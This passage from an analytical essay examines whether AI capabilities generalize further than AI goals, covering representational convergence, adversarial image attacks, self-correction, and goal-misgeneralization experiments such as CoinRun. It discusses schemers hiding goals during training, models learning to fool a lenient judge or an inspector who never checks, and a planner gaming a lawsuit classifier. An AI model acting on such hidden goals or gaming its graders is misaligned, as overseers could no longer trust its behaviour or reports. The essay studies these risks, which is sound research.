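The results for distances were clearer. You and colleagues gave less credit for a shared link if its length differed between the two networks. When a 10% mismatch cut the credit to about 0.39, the local score fell to 39% of its original value and the global score to 35%. Stricter tests were bound to lower the scores, but they also made the scores rise less steeply with capability.

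Disagreement about distances matters little for premise 1, because the natural latent theorem implies only that one learner's summary can be calculated from another's. Each learner can still space things out differently. Disagreement about which things are neighbours would be more of a problem, and the evidence on that depends on how fine a distinction the test requires.

Ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs is about one in a hundred, a fairly coarse grouping. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, looked for ten neighbours in collections of up to 15 million. At that size, the closest match to a photograph of a car may show another car in the same pose, while the closest match to its caption may describe the same make of car in any pose. The overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance.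 When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed steady. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the fall was specific to comparisons between pictures and text.

Some of the gap between vision and language models arises because a language model can't represent details that its caption leaves out. But lengthening captions beyond 100 to 250 words brought little improvement. On a measure that compares the whole ordering of similarities, agreement between vision and language models was only 51% to 58% of the agreement between vision models. Each kind of model represented fine details consistently but arranged them differently from the other kind.

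The trend for more capable language models to be more similar to vision models has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones. On reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the newer models did not follow the line that fitted the 2024 models, and their similarity to vision models levelled off. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to plain text prediction.

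*Representational Convergence is not One Thing* argues that most disputes in this field are about which level of structure should count as "the same". Premise 1 requires representations to agree at whatever level of detail a system's skills depend on, but not to be identical. For a mechanic's skills, agreement on broad categories such as "car" would not be enough.

### Agreement where models fail

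Similar representations are not necessarily good ones. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 16 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Their main comparison covered the 91 pairs formed by 14 of the models. The models' representations were more alike on the problems most of them got wrong. Similarity, measured by CKA, averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved.

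The pattern was clear in science and in misconceptions, negligible in common sense, and reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed at it have to work similarly, whereas other subjects allow many ways to reach a right answer. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, and it needs its own test.

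They also compared the models' layers before and after the point where a simple classifier could start to predict whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, so the models encoded the problems similarly but diverged as they produced answers. Some divergence was to be expected, because the last layers prepare output in each model's own vocabulary of word pieces.

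In a third test, Usama and Chang trained a classifier to predict from one model's representations when that model would succeed, then applied it to another model. The classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the information it used changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. They take this to mean that the models share information about correctness without using it, but a gain of three percentage points is weak evidence that they share much of it.

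The warning about width applies to all the CKA figures here. Each difficulty group had only about 200 problems, and with a width of 3,000, which is typical of models this size, pure noise would score about 0.94, so the absolute values are weak evidence of similarity. Similarity is probably still higher on hard problems, because the groups were of similar size and neighbour overlap was also higher on hard problems (0.645 against 0.584).

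Untrained networks resembled one another more than trained ones did, on both CKA (0.864 against 0.612) and neighbour overlap (0.592 against 0.435). Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity comes from the networks' shared design, and that training makes them less alike. Shuffling the inputs would not remove this kind of similarity, because two untrained networks still share the sentence they both receive. The problem should be much smaller when one network receives a picture and the other a caption, so coarse agreement between vision and language models is better evidence of learned structure than high scores between two language models.

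Models of matter offer another test of convergence, with less human language in the training data. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models, mostly of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take in a molecule as a string of characters and others as atoms with positions in space. The best agreement between these two kinds was still higher than any Huh and colleagues had found between vision and language models. Among models that predict the energy of a material, those with smaller errors were more similar to the most accurate one. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes how researchers mapped seven independently developed models of the forces between atoms into a shared space.

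Nineteen of the 59 models belong to two families, so the models are not 59 independent cases. On familiar materials, models of different designs trained on the same dataset were more alike than models of one design trained on different datasets. Some of the convergence among accurate models may therefore come from shared training data.

One exception was MACE-OFF, a model that predicted the energies of small molecules well but had little in common with the other accurate models. On a broader and more varied set of molecules, it did substantially worse than a model from the family that the others resembled. This is the result to expect if premise 3 is true, because a summary that many learners find should also work in more settings, but it is only one case.

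Edamadaka and colleagues tested materials models on large molecules quite unlike anything in their training data. Nearly all the models performed poorly and produced similar representations that lacked important chemical information. The representations now clustered by model design rather than by training data. So the convergence on useful structure did not extend to the kind of large shift that the argument is about. However, these models were fixed and had limited training data, and a system that could investigate the new molecules might do better.

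### Natural or only convergent

The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes a weaker claim than the natural abstraction hypothesis. It compares learning to evolution. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar shapes, because both needed to move fast through water. That shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid hunt in the same water without one and look nothing like sharks. The essay argues that learners likewise arrive at the same abstractions when they have similar data, designs and training pressures, and may stop agreeing when any of these changes. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, agreement comes mainly from the structure of the world and should survive such changes.

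Nearly all the evidence above fits both views. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a similar point about the Platonic hypothesis, arguing that the observed similarity could arise merely because models develop similar useful structures from large datasets. To tell the two views apart, researchers need cases where the world stays the same and the learner changes.

The essay's main example is image classification. A standard classifier labels ordinary photographs as people would, so it calls a picture of an apple "apple". But someone who knows how the network works can calculate a change to the pixels, barely visible to a person, that makes the network confidently label the same picture "toaster". Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. What the network learned about apples matches the human concept on natural photographs, but not on pictures deliberately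 altered to expose a difference.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tried to bring classifiers closer to human vision. People see an object from many distances and with varying blur, and their eyes make constant small movements. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore gave the network several copies of each image at once. For images 32 pixels wide, the copies had resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, and each had random noise, small shifts and slight changes of contrast and colour. They also combined the predictions of several layers so that no single layer dominated, because earlier layers often still have the right answer when an attack fools the final layer.

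According to the essay, attacks on these classifiers change images in ways that people can understand. To turn a cloud into a mountain, an attack adds a dark outline and reuses the white pixels as snow. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, it makes the elephant green and adds spikes. The essay concludes that learners trained on internet images converge on human-like visual concepts, but only if they are designed to be consistent across scales.

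The evidence that this design brings classifiers close to human vision is weaker than the essay suggests. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their classifiers still labelled about 72% of images correctly under attack on a set with ten categories, and 48% on a set with 100. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the random noise and the method of combining layers had mostly made successful attacks harder to find. They averaged over the noise, attacked a version with a simpler combining rule, and used the altered images against the full system. On the classifiers they trained with the published code, accuracy under attack fell from 62% to 11% on ten categories and from 48% to 14% on 100. A person could interpret the changes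 in some of the altered images but not in others.

The new design changed what the networks learned, which supports the claim that abstractions depend on design, but it didn't make them match human vision. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also note that adversarial examples made for one network often fool networks of quite different designs, though not people. Those networks share features that human vision lacks or ignores. This convergence among networks is enough for premise 1, even though the shared features aren't human-compatible.

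One commenter on the essay replied that the natural abstraction hypothesis relies on pressures nearly all learners share: to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently. The pressure for efficiency is strong, since an exact description of an apple would take about 10²⁵ numbers by the essay's estimate. The commenter thought the hypothesis would lose the strength that makes it interesting if agents had to share more than these two pressures to reach the same abstractions.

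This reply can also explain the image classifiers. A classifier's loss depends only on the label it gives, so training does little to make it predict anything else about an apple, such as its appearance from behind. Human vision has to support many more predictions. The classifiers may have settled on different concepts because they were trained to predict less. To test whether the concepts would still differ under broader training, researchers would need to compare learners of different designs after training them on equally broad prediction.

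*The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) also argues for universal pressures, noting that evolution and engineering have produced similar representations from very different materials. This evidence would be stronger if the two were independent, but engineers often borrow from biology, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan did. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' wish for human-like systems may cause some of the resemblance.

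### Goals, and training by reward

A more basic objection remains, which is that agents with different interests, like the plumber and the jeweller who both use copper, may form different abstractions. Even similarity can depend on the choice of description, since colours close together in one standard colour system may be far apart in another. Information-theoretic definitions such as natural latents avoid this problem with similarity, because relabelling a variable doesn't change how much information it carries. But they don't determine which information an agent will learn. An agent that cared only about where one molecule of a gas ended up would have little use for the gas's temperature.

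The usual reply is that intermediate knowledge in general is useful for many different goals, just as the mouse, the dog and the owner all needed to know where the cat was. If the players of a board game learned how to win only near the end, they would all benefit until then from gathering resources, exploring the board and building tools with many uses. An agent in a complicated world is in a similar position because it can't foresee every subgoal it will have. Whatever its final goal, it benefits from learning how objects move, what other agents are likely to do and where energy comes from.

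The reply applies better to general knowledge than to everything an agent might care about. Few people would arrive at the concept of kosher meat without some contact with Jewish law. An agent may need similarly specialized concepts to describe its final goal, even if its knowledge of physics and biology is conventional. Limited agents also can't learn every useful abstraction, and two with different tasks may learn different ones. These exceptions only slightly weaken the argument about capabilities, because the skills that matter most to it serve many ends. They matter more for whether people could recognize what an AI is aiming at.

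A related worry is that networks trained on shared data might converge on the world as humans record it, rather than on the world itself. Photographs, satellite images and medical scans all record what people chose to measure, with instruments people designed, so adding more human data would not reveal the difference. The models of materials are less affected, because many learn from quantum-mechanical calculations, but physicists still chose the approximations and the materials.

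If breadth of purpose drives convergence, reinforcement learning should produce less of it than pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. In pretraining, learning any regularity in the text can lower the loss. A reward may depend on only a few features of a situation, so a chess program, for example, gains nothing from knowing about weather. Agents trained by reward also choose actions that affect what they see next, so small initial differences between two agents can lead to very different experience. A commenter on the essay suggested that this would matter less in a confined game such as chess than in an open-ended strategy game, where there are many more ways to play.

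The evidence on how reinforcement learning affects convergence is indirect. Huh and colleagues expect their hypothesis to apply only to systems that do many tasks well, because a specialized system can use shortcuts that have little to do with the rest of the world. In one case they found, CLIP, a vision model trained to match pictures with captions, resembled language models more than other vision models did, but the resemblance weakened after further training on sorting images into categories. That further training used labels rather than rewards and removed the captions, so it shows an effect of narrowing the task, not of reinforcement learning. Koepke and colleagues found that similarity to vision models levelled off among models that had finished pretraining and had no later training, just as it did in the full set, so reinforcement learning can't be the main cause of that plateau.

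Reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks should restore much of the pressure toward shared abstractions, since a system that has to write software, run experiments and negotiate can't rely on shortcuts that work only in a single game. Developers also usually apply reinforcement learning to language models after pretraining, so the model starts with the concepts it learned by predicting text. Whether it keeps those concepts probably depends more on how varied the rewarded tasks are than on the use of rewards.

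## How the world corrects mistakes in knowledge and skill

Two systems can describe the world the same way without being equally good at any task. The language models Usama and Chang studied encoded problems similarly but diverged as they produced answers. Premises 2 and 3, which have to explain how skill develops and why it carries over, depend on two mechanisms. During training, almost every kind of task rewards the same general skills, even when the tasks contain mistakes. After training, a system pursuing a goal encounters evidence of its own errors and has a reason to fix them.

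### What faulty training still teaches

The Goodfire essay imagines trainers who put a model in a video game without realizing that it can send only one token (a word or part of a word) per frame. This makes the game much harder, so the model learns it more slowly than they expected, but it may still get better at keeping track of what it is doing over long periods. A model can also learn from cheating, because getting around a good program that checks its answers takes persistence and ingenuity, which are useful elsewhere. The essay suggests that most of this learning happens on a smaller scale. Every line of internet text and every frame of a game contains details the trainers never thought about, and a model that copes with them learns a little about the world.

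A simplified picture of gradient descent shows how these lessons add up. Suppose each task pushes the parameters one unit in a direction that all the tasks share, such as better reasoning about cause and effect, and one unit in a direction specific to that task. After 100 tasks, the shared pushes add up to 100 units, while the task-specific pushes add up to only about √100, or 10, because their directions are unrelated. A bug in one task changes its task-specific push but usually not the shared one.

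If all 100 tasks have the same flaw, however, training reinforces its effects as efficiently as it reinforces the skill. Graders who always prefer confident answers will teach overconfidence, however varied their questions are. A model also stops learning from a task once it can easily beat it. Many reinforcement learning methods compare several attempts at the same task and strengthen whatever the higher-scoring ones did. If a bug gives every attempt full marks, no attempt scores higher than another and the model learns nothing from them. Premise 2 is therefore most plausible for tasks that are hard and varied, with flaws that differ from one task to the next.

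### From a good summary to a good plan

Abstractions help with skill because they let planning take less computation. Suppose an engineer has to pick the cheapest workable combination of engine and propeller for a ship, with 1,000 of each to choose from. Checking every pair takes a million comparisons. But if the engine and propeller affect each other only through the speed of the shaft between them, and there are ten possible speeds, the engineer can find the cheapest engine and the cheapest propeller for each speed, which takes about 20,000 checks. Shaft speed plays the same role here as a natural latent does in prediction, because the two choices are independent once the engineer picks a speed. Any planner that finds such a quantity can shorten its search in the same way, whatever it is building.

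A learner that has the summary still has to do the planning, though. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine everything that can happen on the board, but someone who has only memorized them plays badly. A good player also has to think of promising moves, work out where they lead and abandon the ones that fail. The natural latent theorem doesn't cover these skills. Two learners' latents could translate perfectly into each other even if only one of the learners could plan a journey.

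So premise 3 needs methods of search and planning to carry over as well. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes supports this by pointing out that the same scientific method worked for physics in the 17th century and works for biotechnology in the 21st. Someone can propose explanations and discard the ones that fail without knowing in advance what they will be studying, as long as the world is orderly enough for a failure to be informative.

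### The wrong first digit

The Goodfire essay illustrates self-correction with a model that has learned a bad habit with logarithms. By coincidence, nearly all the logarithm problems in its training data had answers that began with the digit 2. The model learned a sound method of calculation, which it needed for the other digits, but it also learned a bias toward 2 as the first digit. Later it has to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm.

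Engineers could discover the error by measuring how quickly the real bridge's sway fades. As an invented example, suppose that after a gust the sway shrinks to a fifth of its original size over 50 swings. Dividing the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.609, by 50 gives a damping figure of about 0.032 per swing.

1. The habit turns 1.609 into 2.609, so the model uses a damping figure of 0.052 per swing.
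2. With that figure, the simulated sway shrinks to about 7% of its original size after 50 swings. The measurements showed 20%, so the model can see that something is wrong.
3. The model checks its work piece by piece. When it reaches the logarithm, it notices that e² is about 7.4. Since 5 is less than 7.4, the natural logarithm of 5 must be less than 2 and can't begin with a 2.
4. It recalculates without relying on the habit and gets 1.609. The simulation now matches the measurements.

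No trainer took part in this. The model fixed the calculation because its task required an accurate simulation, which it would also have needed to make the bridge collapse. A flaw in its goals, such as a learned preference for flattering people, would not have made the simulation fail.

A system can correct its own error only if the error causes a visible failure, its other skills are good enough to trace the failure to its source, and the outcome affects whether it achieves its goal. If the model had calculated the "measured" sway itself, using the same wrong logarithm, the two figures would have agreed, hiding the error. A model whose only goal was to satisfy an inspector, and which had learned that the inspector never ran the simulations, would have little reason to check them.

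The repair also fixes only one calculation. The faulty habit is still in the model's parameters and may cause the same mistake in the next conversation, unless the model keeps notes or its developers train it on the corrected work.

Self-correction makes the most difference in long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 37% of 100-step tasks without an error. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, that rises to 90%. But if it also spoils one in every hundred correct steps by "fixing" them, its success rate falls to 33%, which is lower than with no checking.

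AI systems can already find and repair faults in practical work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) mentions a case from Anthropic in which its model Claude diagnosed a broken software pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

### Going beyond the training data

Repairing errors makes a system more reliable, but it needs new ideas to get far beyond what its training covered. Byrnes lists three ingredients of open-ended progress: generating ideas, selecting the ones that work, and accumulating the results so that later ideas can build on them. Science and natural selection both have all three.

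Byrnes presents the list partly as a reply to Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who doubts that there will be a sharp left turn. Pope argues that humans pulled ahead of other animals because they pass on far more information to one another, and that language models already share this advantage, so nobody should expect a similar leap from them. Byrnes replies that Pope's argument covers only the generation and spread of ideas. AI systems that did only those two things could still be useful, but people would have to sort the good ideas from the bad, or the output could fill up with nonsense. Systems that could also select and accumulate ideas could go as far beyond present human knowledge as that knowledge is beyond ancient Egypt's.

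Selection works only if a system is better at judging its own work than at producing it, which Pope calls a generator-discriminator gap. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 10% of the time, and accepts 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. A third of the answers it accepts will be right. If training on these answers makes the model right a third of the time, a second round will bring it to 69% and a third to 91%, because each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5.

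A mediocre judge can be enough, as long as it doesn't favour any particular kind of wrong answer. If it accepts one kind of error every time but right answers only 90% of the time, that error will spread faster than right answers during training. The model would then get better at convincing the judge, and its scores would keep rising.

### Evidence and discernment

A system can select ideas by gathering new evidence, for example by running an experiment or testing a program. It can also use what Byrnes calls discernment, which is judging whether an idea is plausible, elegant and consistent with what is already known. The model in the bridge example used both. It compared the simulation with measurements of the real bridge, and it found the faulty logarithm because the answer contradicted its other knowledge.

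Natural selection relies entirely on evidence. Mathematics shows how far discernment can go, because people built it up over centuries without programs to check formal proofs. Byrnes notes that discernment also improves with practice, even when nothing outside the mind supplies the right answers. He cites the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who described himself as clumsy and slow beside his colleagues but had an exceptional sense of which ideas were sound, and rebuilt the foundations of a large part of mathematics.

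Byrnes and Pope disagree about how much this matters for AI. Pope thinks a very rapid takeoff would require AI systems to collect useful new data, for example by running biology experiments much faster than people can. Byrnes objects that the number of experiments is a poor guide to how much people learn. In any science, some researchers discover far more than others from the same amount of measurement, and the data needed to settle a question often already exists in papers that nobody has analysed properly. He thinks developing new technologies and anticipating social problems depend mainly on discernment.

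Byrnes imagines a cynic objecting that the fields without clear tests, such as moral philosophy, economics and military strategy, also seem to make the least progress. Armies give up old strategies only after disastrous defeats, and markets correct bad business ideas by bankrupting the companies that follow them. Byrnes thinks this objection is partly true but goes much too far. It does affect premise 3, because discernment works by checking new ideas against old ones. If the old ones share a mistake, a new idea that repeats it will seem to fit. Mathematicians are partly protected because a single counterexample can refute a claimed theorem, whereas economists may wait years for an outcome and still disagree about what caused it.

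In his 2025 review, Byrnes thought publicly available models had only a little selection and accumulation. They could notice that an idea made no sense, but outside training the correction lasted only as long as the conversation. Some accumulation now happens through the companies that build the models. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI researchers said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key ideas for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model. People were still part of that process.

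### Mathematics and slower subjects

If fast, accurate feedback drives skill, AI systems should do best where such feedback is plentiful. Mathematics fits this prediction. A system can propose any number of proofs and check them with a program such as Lean, which rejects every invalid one. Such a check would have caught the error in Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 proof about natural latents.

Ordinary written proofs don't have this protection. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model, along with formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI revised 14 of the manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. Still, someone found the error within a day, while in many fields people could argue for years about whether a mistake of similar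 importance was a mistake at all.

Judgment is harder to test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, charts the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In November 2026 it added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and in another they had to score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' evaluations useful and that the models scored the arguments less well than people did. It also notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a research direction.

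The feedback explanation predicts these results, but they don't rule out other explanations. Companies have put enormous effort into training models on mathematics and code, partly because these are easy to grade, so the gap may mainly reflect where that effort went. This training also makes success in mathematics weaker evidence for premise 3 than it seems. Even when a theorem is new and outside the training data, the models have practised proving theorems intensively.

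Transfer to tasks unlike those in training is a better test, and the evidence is mixed. Byrnes discusses o1, an earlier OpenAI model that was probably trained to reason on problems with known answers. It improved on new problems in science and mathematics, but Byrnes had heard that models trained this way got slightly worse at poetry. His report was second-hand and concerned early models, so it is only weak evidence that the skill failed to carry over.

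### Measurements from inside the laboratories

Success rates at AI companies show how uneven the same systems can be within a single profession. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the tasks that its researchers give them without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

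| Work given to agents | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to mid-October) |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | – | 25% (August to mid-October) |

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March may not be due only to better skill. They may have learned which tasks suit an agent, which would raise the success rate, or started to trust agents with harder work, which would lower it.

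The gap between 79% and 25% doesn't quite fit the idea that better feedback leads to greater skill. An engineer can run code for serving models and measure its speed, whereas deciding whether a training run looks healthy takes some judgment. The most likely explanation is that the serving task is harder, even though quick feedback helps a system learn it. Serving code has to work within a large existing system and meet several demands at once, while many problems in a training run may be easy to spot.

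The researchers' own comments fit the feedback explanation better. In interviews that The Rundown AI describes, they criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.2 Astra, and credited them to people. But one researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do because benchmark designers favour tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed. He compared estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 41 times Google's.

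Differences between the tasks could explain part of this gap. Benchmark designers remove tasks that are impossible or badly specified, but a busy researcher may give one to an agent without realizing it. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were like this, even a perfect agent would never reach 80% success. Still, faulty tasks are unlikely to explain the full factor of 33, and premise 3 is about a world that includes messy instructions.

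### How much unevenness matters

The evidence counts most against the idea that capabilities all generalize together. Krakovna and colleagues treated this idea as an optional part of the sharp left turn, and the five premises don't require it. A system could be excellent at engineering and poor at judging philosophy, and its engineering skill could still carry over to new situations where its goals led it to do something its makers never wanted.

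But unevenness does weaken the explanation behind premise 3. The Goodfire essay describes the laws of physics and logic as a supervisor that is always present and that no system can escape, but these laws are sometimes very slow to expose an error. A faulty program may crash in a second, while a bad research programme can survive for a decade. A system can't correct itself faster than the evidence arrives, unless its discernment compensates for the delay. How far skill extends beyond training therefore depends on the field, and the argument is strongest for skills that a system can practise and check for itself.

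Weak research judgment could also limit the shift that the argument's proponents fear. A system that can't tell which ideas are worth pursuing will need people to choose them and be slower to create situations its trainers never foresaw. This limit may be temporary, since people can judge ideas well without quick checks.

Software engineering offers quick feedback, and so do some kinds of computer hacking, because a break-in either works or fails. Byrnes counts deploying AGI safely among the problems that have no external source of perfect judgment. AI systems could therefore become dangerous in some fields before they are much help in working out how to make AI safe.

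## Why mistakes in goals are not corrected in the same way

The model in the bridge example could use the real bridge to find a bad logarithm, but not a wrong goal. Premise 4 generalizes this point, but it combines three claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true. First, learners that describe the world in the same terms may still have different goals. Second, training may favour an unintended goal over the intended one when the scores used in training are flawed. Third, a system that revises its own goals will judge each change by the goals it already has.

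### Eight states and 40,320 rankings

Suppose an AI adviser keeps track of three yes-or-no facts about each client, and any capable learner would pick out the same three: whether the client's problem is solved, whether the client is pleased, and whether the client has become dependent on the adviser. These facts combine into 8 possible states, which the adviser could rank from best to worst, without ties, in 8! = 40,320 ways. It could predict the effects of its advice perfectly with any of these rankings, so a loss that scores only predictions would be the same for all of them.

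Training on the adviser's behaviour rules out most of the 40,320 rankings. Suppose dependence takes months to develop and no training session lasts that long, so the adviser only encounters the four states without it. Those four can be ordered in 4! = 24 ways, so if training puts them in the intended order, 40,320 / 24 = 1,680 rankings remain. All of these order the states seen in training the same way, but some put the four states with dependence at the top and others put them at the bottom. The trainers would want each state with dependence to rank below the same state without it. Only 105 of the 1,680 rankings, or one in 16, do this.

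This is a small version of the free parameter Soares described. Convergent abstractions give the adviser concepts for describing its goals but don't determine the ranking. In a follow-up essay, Soares doubts that Wentworth's theory will let people understand an alien mind's concepts, but he praises it as an attempt to solve the actual problem, since people need to find a concept in a system before they can direct the system at it.

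### Whether counting proves anything

Training would have a 15 in 16 chance of going wrong only if it picked among the remaining rankings at random. Belrose and Pope (2024) argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that it doesn't. They were responding to Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, who had argued that training may well produce a schemer, a system that behaves well during training only to serve a hidden goal. His reasoning was that a very wide range of goals could lead to scheming, while only fairly specific ones lead to sincere good behaviour.

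Belrose and Pope answer with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. Researchers trained a network on 992 problems in adding two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that get all the training problems right is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008. Almost all of these functions get nearly every other problem wrong. The network learned to solve new problems, even though counting these functions would lead us to expect it to fail.

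Some networks fit their training data but fail on other data. In another experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, researchers found such networks close to the path that gradient descent took. These networks scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%, but gradient descent ended at a network that scored 98.5%. Training is evidently far from a random selection among the networks that fit the training data.

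The adviser example shows how much this can help. Suppose training favours simple rules, which rank the states by one fact, break ties with another and break any remaining ties with the last. There are 3! × 2³ = 48 such rules, and six of them fit the training sessions. In all six, a solved problem matters more than a pleased client, but dependence can rank first, second or third and can count as good or bad. Three of the six therefore treat dependence as bad, which is a much larger share than one in 16. But favouring simplicity can't raise the share above half, because "dependence is good" is as short as "dependence is bad". A rule that ignored dependence would be shorter still, and an adviser following it would make clients dependent whenever doing so pleased the clients.

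In the addition problems, the simplest rule that fits the data is addition, which is also what the trainers want. The simplest goal that fits the data may not be the one they want. In a comment on the essay, Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are the same argument, because a simpler rule leaves more of the network free to vary, so more networks follow it. Counting networks this way no longer predicts that they will fail at addition, but Byrnes thinks it still predicts misaligned goals, because a mind whose goal is left to chance is simpler to specify than one whose goal is helpfulness.

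Carlsmith, replying to Belrose and Pope, defended a looser version of his argument. If we know only that Bob ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, a reasonable guess is that he ate at a Chinese restaurant. We then learn that he played golf last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. His choice of hobby didn't match the number of venues, but that is little evidence about where he ate. Similarly, the fact that training finds functions that generalize may be little evidence about which goals it favours.

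A 2026 essay, *counting arguments in ai safety*, objects that the result of a counting argument depends on what one counts. It uses Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint. A commenter replied that friendly goals would be a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of goals. The essay's author answered that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, almost none would give it legs, but it isn't hard for selection to produce legs. The question then is whether anything in training selects for the intended goals, which counting can't settle.

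Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained network has a separate part that holds its goal. Keeping a planner general enough to serve any goal is inefficient, so they expect networks to specialize, and they treat goals as descriptions of behaviour. Premise 4 doesn't require a separate part, because the 1,680 rankings could equally be 1,680 patterns of advice that coincide in training and differ later. But a system without a unified goal might fail less dangerously. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner that generates many plans and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, they expect it to pick nonsense that fools the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room, rather than a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling surgery.

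### Experiments with a correct reward

Researchers can find out which goals training favours by building tasks in which more than one goal fits. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misspecification, in which the reward is wrong, from goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization.

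Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The levels varied, but during training the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

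Success rates alone can hide this. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent that ignored the coin still got it in 55.50% by happening to run into it.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues found the same kind of failure in more settings, including a language model that learned from examples in its prompt. The first three rows below describe other experiments by Langosco and colleagues, and the last three come from Shah and colleagues.

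| Task | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cheese in a maze | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Reach a yellow line | Only a yellow line in the maze | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Open chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |
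| Visit spheres in the right order | An expert to follow | A guide that took a wrong order | Followed the guide and kept losing points |
| Collect apples, avoid monsters | Games of 25 steps | Games of 200 steps, with the monsters often gone early | Kept collecting shields against monsters |
| Work out a sum, asking for unknown values | Ten examples with two unknowns each | No unknowns | Asked "What's 6?" before adding 6 and 2 |

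In the sphere task, the agent could observe that it was losing points, but it kept following the guide. It would have scored higher if it had been less skilled. When Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down, it got stuck, and an agent that does nothing usually scores about zero. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues more generally that a better model of the world can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the system then plans more competently toward the wrong goal.

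The two parts of the CoinRun agent apparently learned different wrong goals. The actor, which chose the agent's moves, learned to go right, while the critic, which estimated how much reward to expect, learned to value the wall at the end of the level. The critic gave its highest estimates beside that wall, and seeing the coin made no discernible difference. But when Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials. The mismatch gives some support to Belrose and Pope's doubts that a single part holds the goal.

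These failures were also easy to fix. When 2% of the CoinRun training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent pursued the coin far more reliably. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cited this result against counting arguments, arguing that countless strange rules would also have fitted the mixed levels, yet the agent learned the intended one. The agent in the monster game behaved correctly after training on games of 100 steps, long enough for it to learn what to do once the monsters were gone.

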